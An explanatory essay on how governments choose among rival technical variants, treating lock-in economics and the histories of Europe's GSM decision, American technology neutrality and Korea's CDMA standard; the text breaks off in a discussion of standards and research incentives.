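# How governments have chosen among rival technical variants, and whether they could do so for AI

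## What it means for a government to choose a technical variant

Governments often decide, or help to decide, which of several competing variants of a technology a country will use. Variants are technical designs that serve the same purpose by different means. Western European ministers faced such a choice in 1987. Mobile phone systems differed from country to country, and since 1982 engineers from the national telephone administrations had been comparing designs for a single successor. They settled on a digital system but disagreed over how much radio spectrum each channel should use. Haug (2007), who chaired the group, records in *The Road To GSM* that they split 13 to 2 on this in February 1987. In May the ministers accepted the narrow-channel version, and operators across Europe built it under the name GSM.

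No operator had yet run a commercial network on either design. Officials usually compare variants before many customers have used them, and their decision then steers investment towards the one they chose. Its later success is therefore weak evidence that it was the better variant.

### The instruments, from tight to loose

The most direct way for a government to choose a variant is a design mandate, a rule that prescribes which variant everyone must use. *Coordination and Lock-In* (2006), Farrell and Klemperer's survey of the economics, describes how American regulators imposed a colour television standard whose broadcasts existing black-and-white sets could not show. The regulators soon replaced it with one that those sets could receive.

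Control of radio spectrum comes close to a mandate. The Council of the European Communities' *Council Directive 87/372/EEC* (1987) required member states to reserve two 9 MHz bands by January 1991 for a pan-European digital phone service. The legal text called for a common specification, digital speech and access for subscribers from other member states. Engineers supplied the rest, including the radio design. A firm could still stay out of the business, or build something different on other frequencies if it could get them.

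The wider range of instruments runs roughly as follows, tightest first.

| Instrument | What it leaves open | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Design mandate | Who makes the variant, and at what price | The American colour television standard |
| Reserved spectrum or licence condition | Whether to enter the business | The European bands for digital phones |
| Approved list | Any variant on the list | The American list of acceptable substitutes for ozone-depleting refrigerants |
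| Performance standard, a rule that prescribes a measured result | Every means of reaching the result | The exhaust limits that followed from the American Clean Air Act of 1970 |
| Volume quota | How suppliers make and sell the required amount | The yearly gallons of renewable fuel that American law requires |
| Subsidy | Whether to take the money | The former tax credit for blending ethanol into American petrol |
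| Public purchasing | What everybody else buys | The series of pressurised-water reactors that France's state electricity company ordered |
| State research programme | What firms do with the results | Japan's Fifth Generation computer project of the 1980s |

The order is only a rough guide to how much each instrument determines in practice. A performance standard amounts to a design mandate if only one product can meet it. Legislators sometimes set a standard that no product on sale can meet, with a deadline, which is called technology forcing. Public purchasing stands near the bottom because it binds only the buyer, but where the state's own company is almost the only buyer, as in French electricity, its purchases determine which variant the country uses.

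Governments also use several instruments at once. Temple (2007), in *GSM MoU The Commercial Strategy*, lists reserved spectrum, licensing and a joint purchasing programme among the steps that created a market for GSM. Each would probably have been weaker alone, because spectrum is little use without equipment and manufacturers would not invest in equipment without orders.

A government may also favor one technical variant without officially choosing it. In *Technology Diffusion, Public Policy, and Industrial Competitiveness*, written in the mid-1980s, the economic historian Paul David argued that the United States was already shaping the spread of new technologies on a large scale. It did so through taxes on investment, research funding, the training of engineers, antitrust policy and patent law, but rarely acknowledged it.

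### Network effects, switching costs and lock-in

A phone is worth more to its owner when more people have phones that work with it. Economists call this a network effect. *Network Effects and Switching Costs* (Klemperer 2005) defines it as present when each user's payoff from adopting a good, and the incentive to adopt it, rise as others adopt it. The effect can be indirect. For example, a computer's owner gains nothing directly from a neighbour's identical machine, but a popular machine attracts more software. Railways have network effects too, since a track gauge is more valuable to a railway when more connecting lines share it (*Path Dependence*, EH.net). A compatibility standard, which is a shared specification that lets equipment from different makers work together, gives users one large network without tying them to one firm.

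Two more terms help explain why users stay with a variant. The installed base is the equipment and the users already committed to it. The switching cost is what a user must give up to change to another variant, such as the money to buy new equipment and the time to learn to use it.

Suppose everyone in a country uses variant A, which is worth 100 a year to each of them. Engineers then produce variant B, which would be worth 110 a year to each user if everyone used it. Over five years, B would give each user an extra 50. If switching costs each user 60, people will stay with A, and they should.

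Now suppose that 40 of A's 100, and 44 of B's 110, come from the other people on the same network. A user who moves to B alone gets only 66 a year. Staying with A is worth 500 over five years, and moving is worth the following, after the user has paid to switch:

| Switching cost | Everyone moves to B together | One user moves alone |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 490 | 270 |
| 30 | 520 | 300 |

With the lower switching cost, everybody would gain 20 by moving together, but the first person to move alone would lose 200, so nobody moves. Even if the government paid the whole switching cost, that first person would lose 170. A newcomer with no equipment to give up still does better with A until about 40 per cent of users are on B, if the benefit rises in proportion to the number of users. A state that buys for enough users can move a variant past that point, which is one reason why government purchasing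 matters more than usual in such markets, as Klemperer observes.

Lock-in occurs when a variant is so difficult or expensive to leave that it persists even if a better one exists. *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (Arthur, 1983) illustrates this with an island where cars have just arrived. Drivers don't care whether they drive on the left or the right, as long as they use the same side as others. One side gets ahead by chance, though it is no better than the other, and the remaining drivers adopt it. After that, offering individual drivers a small inducement to change sides would achieve nothing.

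In Arthur's model, a chance lead becomes permanent. Buyers arrive in random order, half preferring variant A and half preferring B, and each sale of a variant makes it worth more to later buyers. Suppose a buyer's preference is worth 10 and each earlier sale adds 1. While the two variants are within ten sales of each other, every buyer takes the one he prefers. Once A leads by more than ten, every later buyer takes A, including those who prefer B. Random arrivals will sooner or later push one variant's lead past ten, but an observer who knows all the tastes and costs still can't predict which variant it will be.

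In this deliberately simple model, buyers cannot wait and do not consider what later buyers will do, and nobody owns either technology or sets its price. Arthur (1989) found in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* that giving buyers rational expectations about later buyers can make lock-in worse. Pricing can counteract lock-in, because a firm whose variant will be better in a few years may sell it cheaply now to build up a base of users. Klemperer accepts that this sometimes cancels an early lead, though he thinks late developers more commonly struggle.

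Economists disagree about how often lock-in does real harm. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis count it as serious only where people would gain from switching even after paying the full cost, and they expect entrepreneurs to find such cases quickly and profit from them. David (2000), in *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for ‘historical economics’*, replies that this test excludes too many cases, because a different first choice might have made the switching cost unnecessary. The example above, with its switching cost of 60, supports him. Staying with A is the right decision, but each user is 50 worse off over the five years than a user in a country that had B on offer at the start and chose it.

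David recommends that governments keep their options open for longer than impatient buyers and sellers would like, and use the time to learn more. He does not conclude that they should pick winners, that is, back a firm or technology before the market has shown which is best. Waiting hurts the people who go without in the meantime. It also reduces the government's influence, because the state has most power over a standard when it knows least about the rivals. David called this problem the blind giant's quandary.

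### Why the record is hard to read

To judge a choice properly, one would have to compare the country that made it with how that country would have developed under a different choice, which no one can observe. David insists that the comparison should cover the whole path, including what users paid and did without along the way, and not just the final outcome. For a technology used across most of the economy, one would have to imagine how the economy itself would have developed differently.

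The evidence also changes while people wait to judge it, because users and engineers prevent the worst effects of bad choices with patches and workarounds. David's example is the repair of old software before the year 2000. Some of that work was a deferred cost of earlier decisions, though people took it for productive investment at the time. When a historian finds a variant working tolerably well, repairs like these may be the reason.

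A country that left the choice to the market is often the best comparison available, but it is a poor control. Countries differ in many other ways, and a market with network effects gives too much weight to the preferences of its earliest buyers, so the variant that wins there can't be assumed to have been the best.

Scholars have argued since the 1980s over whether the QWERTY keyboard is an inferior design that prevailed by historical accident. Liebowitz and Margolis hold that the evidence for its inferiority is mixed or shows a disadvantage of a few per cent at most. Farrell and Klemperer separate two questions that are often confused, whether the design was the best choice when the market settled on it and whether switching would be worthwhile today. Switching may be worthwhile even if the original choice was the best available, and may not be even if that choice was a mistake.

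Some government choices are also much better documented than others. Spectacular successes and expensive failures attract books and inquiries, but a plug-and-socket standard that has worked quietly for decades attracts very little attention, as does a small research programme that closed without a scandal. A success rate calculated from famous cases is therefore weak evidence about government choices in general.

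A choice can look wrong after five years and right after fifteen, so it also matters when the choice is judged. The operators who backed GSM in 1987 planned to have it running in 1991, but *Milestones of the GSM/UMTS Development* (Hillebrand, 2007) dates the first commercial networks to 1992. A critic writing that year would have seen a late project that had hardly been used. In 2006, Farrell and Klemperer wrote that most countries had standardised their second-generation systems, predominantly on GSM.

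One government may support a struggling industry to correct a market failure, and another to pay off the industry's owners. An article for RIETI, a Japanese economic research institute, cites work by the economist Dani Rodrik showing that observational data alone cannot distinguish the two kinds of government. The methods have improved. Juhász, Lane and Rodrik (2024), in *The New Economics of Industrial Policy*, describe the older studies of industrial policy as largely correlational and find the recent ones more favourable to it on the whole. But they acknowledge that the recent studies test only whether a policy produced the response the government wanted in a particular setting. A subsidy for one variant can pass that test because firms built the variant. This does not show whether another variant would have served the country better.

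### Five questions for each case

None of this makes judgement impossible, but it does call for asking the same things of a phone standard as of a nuclear reactor.

1. What were the rivals? Waiting, and leaving the choice to firms, count among them even if nobody argued for either at the time.
2. What did people know when they chose? Trial results deserve more weight than forecasts, and what came out later does not count against the people who decided.
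3. Who chose, and how? A minister, a regulator, a committee of engineers and a state-owned buyer hear from different people and hold different instruments.
4. What would it have cost to reverse? Part of the answer is the users' switching cost and part is legal. Some choices carry an exit clause, a provision that ends or reopens them at a set date or on set evidence. The European phone directive of 1987 had only a duty on the Commission to report on its implementation by the end of 1996. The Council of the European Communities' directive opened the band to systems other than GSM only after an amendment, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2009/114/EC* (2009), 22 years after the original decision.
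5. What is the evidence on outcomes, and what is it a comparison with? Sales of the chosen variant show that people used it. Whether they were better off needs a rival to set beside it: another country, an earlier trend or a variant that survived in some corner of the market.

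## How Europe chose GSM for digital mobile phones

By the mid-1980s Western Europe had five incompatible analogue mobile systems. Engaging with Communications' *GSM (2nd Generation Mobiles)*, a British history of mobile phones, lists TACS in Britain and Ireland, NMT in the Nordic countries and the Netherlands, C-Netz in Germany, Radiocom 2000 in France and RTMI in Italy. A British subscriber's phone did not work across the English Channel. Each system had a small market, which kept equipment expensive. *The Creation of Standards for Global Mobile Communication* (Hillebrand, Rosenbrock and Hauser, 2013) counts only 7.4 million analogue users at the end of 1993, in a region of more than 300 million people.

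In 1979 a world radio conference opened spectrum around 900 MHz to mobile phones, which gave Europe a chance for a fresh start. In June 1982 the Dutch telephone administration warned its counterparts that they would soon fill this band with incompatible systems too, and would then have no common system before the end of the century. The Nordic administrations agreed. CEPT, a body of 26 European postal and telephone administrations, set up a working group called Groupe Spécial Mobile, or GSM. It first met that December under Thomas Haug. Haug recalls doubts about whether the project was realistic, since CEPT's members were rarely unanimous and often ignored the standards they had agreed.

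Dupuis, who led the French delegation, recalls in *Operators' cooperation in early GSM standardisation* (2007) that most of the group's members represented state-owned monopolies that regulated their own markets and protected a national manufacturer. The people judging the designs were therefore also the future buyers, and several had a domestic supplier competing. *Elaboration of NMT and GSM Standards* (Manninen, 2002), a history based on the group's archived papers, records that the group turned down organised cooperation with the Americans in the mid-1980s because it expected more work than benefit. The United States and Canada had made clear that they would not accept a standard they had no part in writing.

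### The rival designs

The group first had to choose between analogue and digital transmission. An analogue phone varies a radio wave in step with the speaker's voice, while a digital phone sends the voice as a string of bits. Digital circuits had already made calculators and personal computers cheap, and digital phones would suit the digital telephone networks the administrations were planning. But radio signals reach a moving car by several routes, and the resulting echoes damage a digital signal more than an analogue one. According to Manninen, speakers at an industry conference in February 1986 still doubted that a digital system would be cheaper, and engineers thought it might at best double capacity. That spring manufacturers told the group they could build a digital system with existing technology but would need at least three years.

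France and Germany nearly adopted a joint analogue standard. Their manufacturers proposed it for the new band in 1983, and it would have kept out the Nordic and British designs. The two countries' administrations dropped the plan in autumn 1984 and commissioned digital prototypes instead. Italy joined them in 1985 and Britain in 1986.

A digital system can divide its spectrum among callers in several ways. With frequency division, each call has its own narrow frequency band. With time division, several phones take turns sending short bursts on one channel. In GSM as eventually built, eight phones share each channel, and each burst lasts just over half a millisecond.

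The time-division designs differed in channel width. Ericsson's narrowband prototype carried 10 calls on a 340 kHz channel. CD 900, a wideband design from the German firm SEL and its partners, carried 60 calls on a 6 MHz channel and separated them by code as well as by time slot. Its backers hoped for more capacity, but an operator would need a large unbroken block of spectrum to connect even one call.

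### The Paris trials

France and Germany had commissioned four prototypes, and Nordic firms and laboratories put forward four more. In June 1986 the group decided to use the trials to choose a general method rather than adopt any one firm's prototype. CNET, the French state telecommunications laboratory, hosted the trials from mid-October 1986 to early January 1987.

Few people expected the Nordic designs to do well. Early in 1986 Finnish officials thought the wideband design would probably win, but they may have exaggerated its chances because they were also trying to justify public money for a Finnish prototype. The Swedish administration had to make major changes to its entry a couple of months before the final tests.

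Haug lists six criteria for the selection:

1. efficient use of spectrum
2. voice quality
3. whether hand-held phones would be practical
4. whether the system could carry data
5. the cost of the phone
6. the cost of the network

A digital system had to match analogue on all six and be clearly better on at least one. During 1986 the group added two more criteria, technical risk and ease of managing the spectrum. Manninen reproduces its verdicts, which name the better option in each pair:

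| Criterion | Analogue or digital | Frequency or time division | Narrowband or wideband |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice quality | Even | Even | Even |
| Spectrum efficiency | Even | Even | Narrowband |
| Network cost | Digital | Time division | Narrowband |
| Phone cost | Digital | Time division | Narrowband |
| Hand-held phones | Digital | Time division | Narrowband |
| Data and other new services | Digital | Time division | Even |
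| Risk | Analogue | Frequency division | Narrowband |
| Spectrum management | Even | Frequency division | Narrowband |

The group knew that going digital was risky. A British paper had warned in autumn 1986 that the necessary chips should exist by 1990 but might not be cheap enough until the late 1990s. The cost assessments were forecasts, since nobody had yet manufactured any of the designs in volume.

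Narrowband's advantage over wideband was clearer, though it depended partly on European conditions. Several countries already had analogue networks in part of the band, and some wanted competing operators to divide the rest. Wideband's 6 MHz channel fitted badly into what was left, and shrinking it to fit a 5 MHz block would have lost much of the capacity that was its main attraction. The comparison might have been closer in an empty band, and Germany, where the wideband research began, had been the country most eager to keep analogue systems out. But even the French and German delegations did not challenge the technical evaluation, and they accepted that narrowband would meet their own needs.

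### From Madeira to Bonn

The two countries backed wideband anyway. Haug remembers that their senior officials preferred it, although their engineers preferred narrowband. Selian, in *3G Mobile Licensing Policy*, a case study for the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), attributes the governments' positions to their manufacturers' investments, since SEL and the French firm Alcatel had invested in wideband, and Ericsson and Nokia in narrowband. Dupuis also describes a disagreement about method. Alcatel was offering a finished design that had performed well but was largely proprietary, while most delegations wanted to write a specification together from everyone's contributions.

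The group met in Madeira from 16 to 20 February 1987. Fifteen administrations took part, with the British delegates also acting for Ireland. They agreed on digital transmission, time division and a German method of coding speech, with a French addition. Britain's decision to support narrowband seems to have shifted the argument over channel width, and the final count was 13 to 2 in favour of narrowband. That majority was not enough under CEPT's rules, so the group formally asked France and Germany to reconsider "for the sake of European unity and the future of the GSM project".

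It also adopted narrowband as a working assumption, which needed no final decision. Engineers could now start on the detailed specifications, and manufacturers joined the working parties that spring. France and Germany could still withhold formal approval, but every week of work made it harder to return to wideband.

Accounts of the next three months differ. Dupuis writes that the French and German administrations made every effort to join the majority, meeting repeatedly with Alcatel and with each other. *All agreed*, a company history from Ericsson, which was on the winning side, presents France as the only holdout and Alcatel as the source of the resistance. In this version, Alcatel's head of mobile technology gave way after he found support for narrowband on all sides at a seminar in Brussels in early April. Östen Mäkitalo, a Swedish engineer, says in the same book that the French then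 submitted "one or two trivial improvements" for the sake of appearances. One changed how the signal carries its bits. Hillebrand and colleagues write that this change allowed more efficient error correction, so it probably had technical value as well.

On 19 May ministers and officials met in Bonn and confirmed the choice of narrowband. According to Ericsson, 15 countries signed, but the Science Museum's catalogue entry for the *Official UK copy of the Bonn GSM mobile phone agreement, 1987* lists only four signatories, for France, Germany, Italy and Britain. At French request the declaration also required frequency hopping, in which a phone keeps switching channels so that no call stays on a bad one. Dupuis believes that GSM would soon have lost to a rival technology without it, though he is French and is judging a French contribution.

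Manninen doubts that the project was ever in danger. In December 1986, European heads of government had called for a special effort to agree on standards, and a draft of the operators' agreement was already up for discussion in Madeira. He suspects that much of the apparent crisis was a quarrel inside the French government.

### What the law required and what the operators promised

Two separate instruments created a market for the design. The first, the Council of the European Communities' directive of 25 June 1987, reserved the spectrum. Its definition of the service could also have covered a wideband system, and it did not oblige anyone to build a network. In a non-binding companion, *Council Recommendation of 25 June 1987* (1987), the Council urged administrations to plan a gradual move from their existing systems.

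Reserving spectrum caused problems even while the spectrum sat unused. The British government withheld the top 10 MHz of the mobile band from its two analogue operators while they were still expanding. The decision was controversial, and the government eventually released military frequencies to relieve congestion, especially around London.

The orders for equipment came from telephone operators. Stephen Temple, an official in the British Department of Trade and Industry, drafted a Memorandum of Understanding that the operators signed in Copenhagen on 7 September 1987. They promised to build their next networks to the common standard and to open them in 1991. Temple explains in Ericsson's history that the commitment to the standard gave manufacturers a market to plan for, and the opening date gave the project momentum.

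Published counts of the signatories differ, but most can be reconciled. Manninen counts 14 operators, two of them British, from 13 countries, plus the British trade department, for a total of 15 signatures. *Global Mobile Communication is 20 years old* (2007), published by the operators' trade association, GSMA, lists the same 13 countries but dates Spain's signature to 10 September. That leaves 13 operators from 12 countries on the original signing day, which matches the figures in Tech Insider's *GSM Milestones*.

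The memorandum was looser than its reputation suggests. Manninen notes that it carried no legal sanctions, and that under its purchasing clause operators were asked both to encourage a strong European industry and to buy whatever was most cost-effective. But operators signed ten contracts for network equipment in autumn 1988, which Hillebrand and colleagues regard as the point of no return.

Patents caused more trouble. The group had asked firms entering the trials to promise royalty-free licences within the CEPT countries. A wider plan for a patent club failed, probably because the American manufacturer Motorola resisted it. The large suppliers then licensed their patents to one another. Temple concedes that the attempt to give all manufacturers equal terms did not entirely succeed. Although the GSM specification was public, firms with patents to trade could build equipment to it more easily.

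The first GSM call took place in Finland on 1 July 1991. Vodafone switched on its British network that December, when hardly any handsets were available. According to Temple, Mannesmann, a new German operator, pushed manufacturers hardest for phones because it had no alternative to GSM. Europe had more than a million GSM users by the end of 1993.

By then GSM had spread beyond the band reserved for it. In 1989 the British government offered licences for new networks around 1.8 GHz, where the directive did not apply, and did not specify the technology. A slight majority of the more developed responses favoured designs based on cordless telephones. But the new networks were supposed to open in 1992, and GSM would be ready soonest. All three winning bidders had based their proposals on GSM.

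### Twenty-two years in one band

The original directive never mentioned GSM by name, but officials came to read it as reserving the 900 MHz band for GSM alone. That reading excluded GSM's successor, the third-generation (3G) system UMTS, from the band. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2008) described the rule as an obstacle to technological progress.

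Radio waves at 900 MHz travel further and penetrate buildings better than those at the higher frequencies UMTS had to use. Operators therefore needed more base stations for the same coverage, and rural areas waited longer for mobile data. The Commission did not quantify these effects, and it was arguing for its own amendment. The restriction did little harm in the 1990s, when there was no UMTS equipment to use in the band.

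The delay is easier to criticise from 2006, when CEPT's engineers reported that the two systems could share the band and CEPT recommended opening it. Changing the old directive required a new one, which the European Commission did not propose until November 2008. The amendment followed in September 2009. Even then, the Commission wanted GSM to keep its protection in the band as long as there was reasonable demand.

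### The third generation

UMTS used a radio method called WCDMA, in which all phones transmit over the same wide channel at the same time and the receiver picks out each call by its code. The wideband design that Europe turned down in 1987 had also used codes. So did WCDMA's main rival, CDMA2000, but operators who already ran an American code-based system could upgrade to it fairly easily. WCDMA was incompatible with every network then in service.

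Gandal, Salant and Waverman (2003), in *Standards in wireless telephone networks*, suggest that Europeans may have preferred WCDMA because it put their manufacturers on an equal footing with firms that had a head start in code-based systems. Europe chose the standard through the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), which had taken over the GSM group in 1989. ETSI weighted its members' votes by their turnover in Europe and required 71 per cent for agreement, which favoured European manufacturers. ETSI approved WCDMA in 1999, well before any equipment was available.

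The American firm Qualcomm, which promoted CDMA2000 and had no significant revenue in Europe, appealed to American and European regulators, and the American government supported it. Gregson reports in *U.S. cautious about EC plans for multiple standards* that the European commissioner Martin Bangemann offered a compromise in which operators could use any technology as long as at least one network used WCDMA. American officials replied that operators still had to use a standard approved by ETSI, which had approved only WCDMA and upgrades of GSM. The Commission then planned to ask ETSI to standardise every 3G technology that the ITU had accepted. A Qualcomm manager attributed the change to Europe's obligations under world trade rules. According to Gandal and colleagues, the concession had almost no practical effect, because most European operators wanted WCDMA anyway.

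By then the choice looked doubtful. The European Union had required 3G services by the end of 2002, and no operator in its member states had met that deadline with WCDMA. At the end of January 2003, CDMA2000 had almost 32 million subscribers worldwide and WCDMA had 160,000. Gandal and colleagues warned that if CDMA2000 succeeded and WCDMA failed or lagged far behind, Europe's policy might prove "a very costly public policy decision". The subscriber figures exaggerated the gap somewhat, because CDMA2000 was an upgrade of existing networks, while operators had to build WCDMA from scratch.

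WCDMA recovered, and Temple observes that phones that worked on both GSM and the new networks eased its introduction, because customers could use GSM where there was no 3G coverage. In 2007 the GSMA reported more than 120 mobile broadband networks in 61 countries using the line of standards that began with GSM. It also put the GSM family's share of the world market at 85 per cent, but that figure includes older GSM phones, so it shows little about WCDMA.

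Stronger evidence comes from the next generation. From 1998 a worldwide partnership called 3GPP took over developing UMTS, made it faster and extended it into the fourth-generation system LTE. In a foreword to the book by Hillebrand and colleagues, Balázs Bertényi of 3GPP writes that LTE united the entire industry behind a single mobile broadband system. Although WCDMA arrived late in Europe, the operators who adopted it had an upgrade path.

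## American and Korean phone standards, and what the comparison shows

American regulators let each phone operator choose its own digital system. The South Korean government chose one system for the whole country, as European governments had, but it picked a largely untested design that Korean manufacturers did not want.

### Free choice in the United States

The United States had started with a single standard. In the early 1980s the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telecommunications, approved one analogue system, AMPS, and licensed two operators in each area, one of them the local telephone company. Americans could use the same phone across the country. *The Evolution of Markets Under Entry and Standards Regulation* (Gruber and Verboven, 2000) cites official American estimates that a year's service in 1991, including the phone, cost an average of $1,500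 in the United States, $2,000 in Britain, $4,000 in Japan and $5,700 in Germany.

Unlike the Europeans, the Americans had no patchwork of analogue systems to replace, and they cared more about keeping existing AMPS phones usable. When the FCC released new spectrum in 1994, it let the companies that won licences in the auctions, which began that December, use any system they chose. It also let existing operators convert their analogue spectrum to digital. In *Migration to 3G Technology Standards* (2003), Nunno, a member of the FCC's staff, calls this policy technology neutrality, the principle that rules should not favour one variant over another that achieves the same end.

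American operators built networks with four digital systems:

| System | How calls share a channel | Main national operators in 2003 |
|---|---|---|
| D-AMPS | Three calls take turns on an old analogue channel | AT&T Wireless, Cingular |
| GSM | Eight calls take turns on a wider channel | T-Mobile, with AT&T Wireless and Cingular adding it |
| iDEN | Calls take turns, in another version of time division | Nextel |
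| CDMA | All calls use the channel at once, and codes separate them | Sprint, Verizon |

These operators connected their networks through common protocols, so a customer of any network could call a customer of any other, even if their phones used different systems. Gandal and colleagues argue that interconnection can substitute for compatibility because it gives phone users most of the network effect without a shared radio design.

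When a country has several phone standards, a phone works only where its own system has coverage, and a customer who changes operator may have to buy a new one. Manufacturers also lose some economies of scale. The coverage problem shrank as the networks grew, and by 2003 D-AMPS, GSM and CDMA each reached nearly all of the United States. But an American with a CDMA phone could not use it in Europe.

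The market did not keep all four systems either. By 2003 AT&T Wireless and Cingular were building GSM networks on top of their D-AMPS ones, and the trade group that promoted D-AMPS had dissolved. The two companies had to pay for a second network, and their customers would eventually need new phones. Letting companies choose their own systems did not prevent a bad choice, but it confined most of the cost to the companies that made it and their customers.

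### How code division works

With code-division multiple access (CDMA), each phone on the shared channel has its own code, a rapid sequence of pluses and minuses. The phone sends a 1 by transmitting its code and a 0 by transmitting the code with every sign reversed.

Suppose one phone has the code + + − − and sends a 1, while another has the code + − + − and sends a 0, which it transmits as − + − +. The two signals add up to 0, +2, −2, 0. To recover the first call, the base station multiplies these four numbers by the first phone's code and adds the results. The total is +4, which means the phone sent a 1. Doing the same with the second phone's code gives −4, which means that phone sent a 0.

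Real codes are much longer and the calls do not cancel exactly, so each additional call adds some noise. But a receiver can also use the codes to screen out calls from neighbouring cells, so every cell can use all of an operator's frequencies. In a time-division network, neighbouring cells have to use different frequencies.

CDMA's supporters expected this to increase capacity greatly. When they first announced improvements of about 20 times over existing digital systems, sceptics suspected them of trying to delay orders for time-division equipment. By 2000, according to Gruber and Verboven, the common guess was an advantage of about 30 per cent, and Nunno reports that GSM's supporters denied there was any.

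CDMA reached American customers because operators could try it without first persuading a regulator or a committee, an option that operators with European licences at 900 MHz did not have. Large telephone companies, including Bell Atlantic and Nynex, committed to CDMA, and other companies began to take it seriously.

### Korea's choice

South Korea had adopted the American analogue standard. Demand for mobile phones rose sharply after the government lifted security restrictions on them around the time of the 1988 Seoul Olympics, and the network became congested. In 1988 the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a state laboratory, proposed developing a digital system, and the government began funding the work in 1989.

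ETRI first aimed to develop a time-division system, though accounts differ on which one. ETRI's *CDMA* (2015) describes a project based on the American D-AMPS standard. *Korea achieved the impossible within 20 years*, a newspaper column by Choi, a management consultant, reports that ETRI was said to have favoured GSM. Another ETRI history, *The Key Player that Opened the 1 Phone Per Person Era*, attributes the preference for GSM to Korean companies, which may explain the confusion.

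The institute changed its plans after learning of a mobile test system that the American firm Qualcomm had built. It believed CDMA could serve ten times as many subscribers as analogue and three times as many as time division. It also wanted to reduce Korea's dependence on foreign technology. European and American firms were already close to selling time-division equipment, but only Qualcomm was ahead in CDMA. On 6 May 1991 ETRI and Qualcomm agreed to develop a CDMA system together.

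Korean manufacturers and academics objected that nobody had proved CDMA in commercial use. ETRI recalls a period when its researchers spent more time persuading people than doing research. The government was divided too. The commerce ministry wanted the country's second mobile operator to use time division, and the communications ministry responded by moving the CDMA deadline forward two years, to 1995.

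In July 1993 ETRI and Qualcomm fell out over how to connect the radio network to telephone exchanges. Qualcomm wanted a new kind of exchange, while ETRI preferred to adapt the model Korea already had. ETRI went ahead without waiting for Qualcomm's detailed designs and made its first test call on 17 April 1994. ETRI dates the government's decision to make CDMA the national standard to May 1994, but Choi dates it to 1992. If ETRI is right, the formal mandate came only after a prototype had worked, and the government took less of a risk than the 1991 agreement suggests.

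Commercial service began in 1996, on 1 January according to Choi and in April according to ETRI. Both call it the world's first. By ETRI's count, Korean firms had made all 1.02 million mobile phones sold in the country by the end of that year.

The export record is harder to interpret. In 2010 Choi wrote that Korean firms supplied about 40 per cent of the world's handsets and had overtaken Nokia in the United States, the largest market for CDMA phones. An early start with CDMA probably helped them there. But the GSM family of standards already dominated the world market, so many of the handsets Korean firms sold must have used it. Choi also estimated Korea's gains from CDMA at hundreds of billions of dollars, but gave no source.

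Korea came to depend less on foreign equipment than on foreign patents. Qualcomm still held patents on CDMA and, as Nunno notes, earned royalties when manufacturers and operators used them.

Japan used a similar method and had less success abroad. Its government mandated a Japanese time-division system called PDC, which no other country adopted. Seo (2010), in *The Significance of Government's role in technology standardization*, concludes that PDC helped the home market grow quickly but gave Japanese manufacturers no opportunity to expand abroad in the 1990s. Korean manufacturers had an export market for CDMA phones partly because American operators had been free to choose CDMA.

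CDMA was also only one of the Korean state's bets. In December 1990 the science minister announced 14 key technologies for the country to develop. Choi's list includes electric cars, high-definition television and "AI computers", but no mobile phone system. The next minister cut the list to 11 and dropped the AI computers. Years later a government committee named CDMA one of the country's 70 representative achievements in science and technology, along with WiBro, a wireless broadband system that ETRI also developed. The mobile industry later united behind a different broadband system, LTE. A fair test of Korea's method would have to count WiBro and the abandoned projects as well as CDMA.

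### Did a single standard speed up adoption?

In 2001 there were 76 mobile subscribers for every 100 people in the European Union and 44 in the United States, according to Nunno. Korea had 62 and Japan 58. Many people credited GSM with Europe's lead, but Europe and the United States differed in other ways that affect adoption.

Europe started earlier, with at least one GSM operator in every country by the time the first big American auction ended in March 1995. European callers also generally paid for calls to mobile phones, while American subscribers usually paid to receive calls as well, which made a phone less attractive to people who seldom used one. Gandal and colleagues mention this difference in charging as a possible influence but do not test it. Competition, however, should have helped the United States catch up, because American cities typically had four or five operators after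 the auctions, while European Union rules led to at least three in each country.

Gruber and Verboven tried to separate some of these influences with annual data on 140 countries from 1981 to 1997. They assumed that adoption follows an S-shaped curve, which is steepest when half of the eventual users have a phone. If *p* is the share of eventual users who already have one, the curve is

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *bt*

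where *t* is the year, *a* measures how advanced the country is and *b* how fast adoption grows. They then estimated how *b* changed when a country had rival systems. Their model allowed for the date of the first licence and for competition between operators. Most versions also allowed for income, the size of the fixed telephone network and the waiting list for a fixed line. None allowed for who paid for calls.

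In the simplest of the four versions of the model, rival analogue systems reduced *b* by 0.134. Suppose 5 per cent of a country's eventual users have a phone, and *b* is 0.5 with a single system. Five years later, 39 per cent would have one with a single system, and 25 per cent with rival systems. The paper's text describes the effect as significant in all four versions, but its table of results shows that the effect was smaller and not statistically significant in the most flexible one.

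It is also uncertain whether a second system slowed adoption or slow adoption led countries to add one. France and Italy began with analogue systems that had trouble passing a call from one cell to the next, and both later added a second system. Japan added one under American trade pressure, after slow growth with the first. In such countries, adoption may have been slow before the second system arrived.

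The digital results are much weaker. In the simplest version, rival systems again appear to have slowed adoption, by 0.090, but in two of the other three they appear to have sped it up. None of the four estimates is statistically significant. Only eight countries had rival digital systems in 1997, so the margin of error is very wide. For the country described above, the simplest version's 95 per cent range for the share of eventual users who had adopted after five years would run from 8 to 66 per cent.

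Gruber and Verboven nevertheless suggested in 2000 that the benefits of competing digital systems had roughly cancelled out those of a single standard. But in the revised version, *The evolution of markets under entry and standards regulation* (2001), they wrote that it was "too early to draw reliable conclusions" about digital systems, though the available evidence suggested benefits similar to those of analogue standards. The revision better reflects the limited evidence from so few countries, so the 2000 paper is poor support for the claim that a single standard made no difference to digital phones.

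Its results on licensing are firmer. Competition between digital operators raised *b* by 0.14 to 0.17 in all four versions, and countries that issued their first licences late were slow to catch up. Gruber and Verboven cite an estimate by the economist Jerry Hausman that delays in licensing analogue phones cost the American economy $100 billion. A government that spends years looking for the right standard could easily lose more from the delay than it gains by finding it.

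### A shared standard and the incentive to do research

A standard that speeds up adoption could also slow the search for something better. Cabral and Salant (2009) explore this in *Evolving Technologies and Standards Regulation*, using a model of two firms that both have an old technology and can do research to reach a new one. Salant also worked with Gandal on the 2003 paper expressing doubts about Europe's choice for 3G, so the two papers are not independent criticisms.

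In each period the firms decide whether to adopt a common standard, and then each chooses how much to spend on research. Spending more raises a firm's chance of success. If they share a standard, any improvement by one firm belongs to both. If they have separate designs, the firm that succeeds can bargain with the other over the terms of access. The model favours standardisation at the outset, because it assumes that a common standard always raises the firms' combined profits in the short run.

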